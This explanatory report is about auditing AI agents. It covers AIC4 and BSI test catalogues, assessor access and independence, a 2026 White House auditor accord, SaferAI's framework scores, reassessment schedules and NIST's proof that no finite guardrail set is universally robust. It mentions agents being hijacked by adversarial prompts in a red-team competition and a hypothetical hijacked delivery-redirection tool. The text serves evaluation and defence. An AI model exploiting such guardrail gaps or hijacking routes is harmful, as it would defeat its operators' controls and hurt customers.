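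A customer has to read an AIC4 report critically, because the German office neither chooses the auditors nor reviews their reports, and there is no AIC4 certificate. The office has decided not to update the catalogue while international work on test criteria continues. The catalogue concentrates on techniques such as random forests and deep neural networks, so someone assessing an AI agent would have to add questions about its tools and permissions.

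BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) suggests methods and tools for both document-based and technical testing. A summary by the consultancy d-fine, also titled *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas, each with requirements and suitable test methods. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), by a consultant at the German security firm usd, points out that the catalogue prescribes no specific methods, thresholds or testing processes, and that meeting its criteria doesn't automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. A developer can use the catalogue as a list of topics, but still has to derive every threshold.

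The two kinds of testing find different faults. Suppose the laptop company's documents state that the redirection tool rejects orders from any account other than the customer's own. In a document check, the assessor looks for the rule in the design, the name of the person who approved it and a procedure for changing it. In a technical test, the assessor logs in as one customer and tries to redirect another customer's delivery. The documents can be complete while the live tool fails to enforce the rule. The tool can also pass the technical test even though the company has no procedure to stop the next update from removing the rule.

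### What each level of access allows

How much of this an assessor can do depends on access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which an assessor can combine.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What the assessor still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: send queries and read the outputs | Run new attacks and measure how often they succeed | How the developer chose the threshold, and how many tests failed before the one it reported |
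| White-box: also inspect the weights and intermediate computations | Build stronger attacks from the model's gradients, and check that the live weights are the tested ones | The same |
| Outside-the-box: read code, documentation, data and internal test results | Trace each number, count failed tests and check where training data came from | Whether the live system behaves as the documents describe |

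Internal documents are usually more useful than model weights for checking a rationale. An assessor who can only query the system might show that attacks succeed more than 0.5% of the time, but could never discover that the board tolerated €50,000 and someone entered €100,000. White-box access matters more for claims about the worst case, such as certified robustness or the results of a backdoor scan. The laptop company can't grant white-box access because the weights belong to its supplier.

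The report should state the assessor's level of access next to each conclusion. "We found no successful attack" is much weaker evidence from an assessor who could send 200 queries than from one who had also studied the agent's code and instructions. If the developer refused a request for access, the report should record the refusal and the question the assessor wanted to answer.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

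An assessor hired by the developer has a commercial reason to keep the developer happy, even if nobody asks for a favour. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes two ways a favourable report can mislead. The assessor may have helped design the controls it later judges, or the client may have agreed a scope so narrow that it excludes the major risks.

Letting developers choose their own assessors can do as much damage as letting them pay for the assessment. Suppose a weak rationale has a 10% chance of fooling any one assessor, and the developer asks five firms for a preliminary opinion before hiring one. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one approves is 41%. The developer can then hire a firm that approved by mistake, even if all five are honest. To prevent this, the developer can disclose every assessor it approached, or someone who bears the risk, such as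 a large customer or an insurer, can choose the firm. A fee that doesn't depend on the result reduces the pressure to approve, but it doesn't stop the developer from picking a favourable assessor.

Desai also wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, document how they manage conflicts, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Accreditation can be a further check on competence and impartiality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments, and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work. But the proposals are sensible, and most cost a developer little.

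On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which leading AI companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai's main criticism is that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord also set no dates, but the companies agreed on them in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which apply to SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

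| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

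According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should make sure models don't access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". This is close to controllability, but a developer would have to define "unexpected" before anyone could measure it.

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The order of the dates is also awkward, because the auditors arrive up to a month before the minimum standards they might audit against, and the board committees could meet before any auditor has reported. A company that wanted a useful audit would use the contract to agree on scope, access and a reporting date.

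It is unclear how many firms could do this work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and estimated its value at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Few of them are likely to have the skills to assess a frontier model (one of the most capable available).

### What an outside evaluation found

An auditor at one of these companies would probably start with its safety framework, the policy describing how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, shows that such a document may give an auditor little to work with. In December 2025 it scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers published each of the 780 scores with supporting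 quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so an outsider can dispute any single judgement.

The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it matched the best developer's result on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
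| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The best score for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, was lower than the best score in any other area. No developer scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it tolerates. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without any measurable condition. Most frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a step, an auditor can find a breach only if the company didn't consider it.

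Vague wording may also give developers a legal advantage. California's SB-53 law requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A developer is easier to fine if its framework commits to a numerical threshold instead of a vague description, so a law of this kind works better if it also requires measurable thresholds.

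Few frameworks included a way for anyone inside the company to challenge a decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve developers scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their actions. A careful company with a short document would score badly, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring was partly subjective and rewarded the presence of a commitment more than its quality. Their criteria also follow a model framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos co-wrote the study, so 18% partly measures distance from one group's ideal. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because at least one competitor had already made each commitment included in it. The researchers also found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without explaining why. An auditor should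 therefore compare the current framework with older versions, and a score from December 2025 may not apply to either.

### When a pass expires

A passing result applies only to the system, attacks and conditions that were tested. Owotogbe and colleagues note that evidence of robustness can become outdated when the model, its data or the conditions of use change after deployment. The developer should decide in advance what reassessment each kind of change requires, because retesting everything after every small change would be expensive and would tempt people not to report changes.

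| Change | What it undermines | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning or an update by the supplier | Every measured rate | Repeat the full test with fresh attacks |
| New documents in the retrieval store | The integrity results | Check who added and approved them, then test for hidden instructions |
| A new tool or permission | The scope, and the loss per successful attack | Revise the threat model and the threshold, then test |
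| New standing instructions | The attack success rate | Repeat the full test, because one added sentence can open a way in |
| A newly published attack | The assumption that the testers were as good as real attackers | Try the attack on the agent at once |
| More attacks, or more expensive deliveries | The threshold, but not the measured rate | Recalculate the limit and compare it with the old upper bound |

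After a change, the company may need an answer within hours, while a full test takes weeks. A quick test can detect a large increase in the attack success rate in the meantime, but it will probably miss a small one. If an update has raised the rate to 5%, there is a 95% chance of at least one successful attack in 59 sessions, but there will probably be none if the rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.6%. A quick test with no successful attacks is a reason to leave the agent running until the full test is done, but the company can't claim before then that the agent meets its limit.

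A supplier's unannounced update is the hardest change to catch. The company can require notice in the contract. It can also send the agent the same few hundred ordinary questions every day and look for a sudden shift in the answers. A shift would mean that the old test may no longer apply, but it wouldn't show that the agent had become less secure.

Fixed reassessment dates are a useful backstop for changes that nobody noticed. The German office recommends that customers request new AIC4 and C5 reports regularly, for example once a year. A yearly report is too infrequent for a system whose supplier updates the model every quarter, because it would describe an old version for most of the year. Desai cites an American scheme for AI agents that combines a conventional audit of controls with technical tests every three months.

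Some regulators are moving away from one-time approval. QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* describes guidance from BaFin, the German financial regulator, that shifts testing from approval at launch to continuous assurance. The guidance also makes a firm's management ultimately accountable for the risks and expects managers to know enough to assess them. ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008 covers continuous auditing.

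For the laptop company, continuous auditing could mean running 20 attack sessions a day against a test copy that always matches the live agent. After 78 days it would have the full sample of 1,549 sessions, and it could then drop the oldest sessions as it added new ones. Such a rolling sample can mix versions of the agent. If the supplier replaces the model on day 70, most of the sample comes from the old model, and the overall rate could look acceptable for weeks even if the new model is less secure. The company therefore has to restart the count whenever the model, instructions or tools change. It also needs to renew the attacks, because repeating old ones only shows whether the agent still resists those.

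### What NIST's proof shows about fixed protections

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. Guardrails here are the rules, filters and other controls that stop a system from doing what its operator forbids. The result seems to bear directly on how long a pass can last, but the theorem itself is narrower than the announcement. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem in four steps:

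1. The forbidden prompts are infinite in number, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence.
2. For a chosen number *n*, consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
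3. Suppose a checker could verify this statement for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
4. This program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for the search. For a large *n* it is shorter than *n*, yet it outputs a prompt that no program this short can output, which is a contradiction.

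So for any checker, there are true statements about forbidden prompts that it can never verify. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The unverifiable statement is about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that rejects every prompt would be impractical, but it would let no attack through. The search in step 3 also relies on being able to tell which prompts are forbidden.

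Real systems accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so Vassilev also gives a version for a finite number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are still about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so no developer can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

The practical conclusion has good experimental support, whether or not the further step is right. In the red-teaming competition that NIST described earlier, attackers hijacked agents based on all 13 models. Vassilev's argument about language is also persuasive. People can hide a harmful request in a poem, a role-play or an ambiguous sentence, and a finite list of rules is unlikely to cover every case.

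Even if every set of guardrails has a gap, the proof doesn't show where the gap is, how often attacks succeed or how much effort it takes to find a successful one. NIST stresses that the proof doesn't tell attackers how to build an attack. The laptop company can therefore still claim an attack success rate of at most 0.5%, but it should not claim that no prompt can ever hijack its agent. The proof concerns information that a system holds and has to protect, so an absolute rule such as "the agent has no access to payment details" remains a sound criterion if the assessor has checked the permissions.

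NIST recommends three continuing measures: red teams that look for new attacks before criminals find them, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev describes the goal as making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. For the laptop company, that means rechecking its assumption that a session costs an attacker €50, since a cheaper method would make attacks profitable again at the same success rate. It also means deciding now who may switch off the redirection tool when someone publishes a working attack, and how staff will handle deliveries until the agent has passed a new test.
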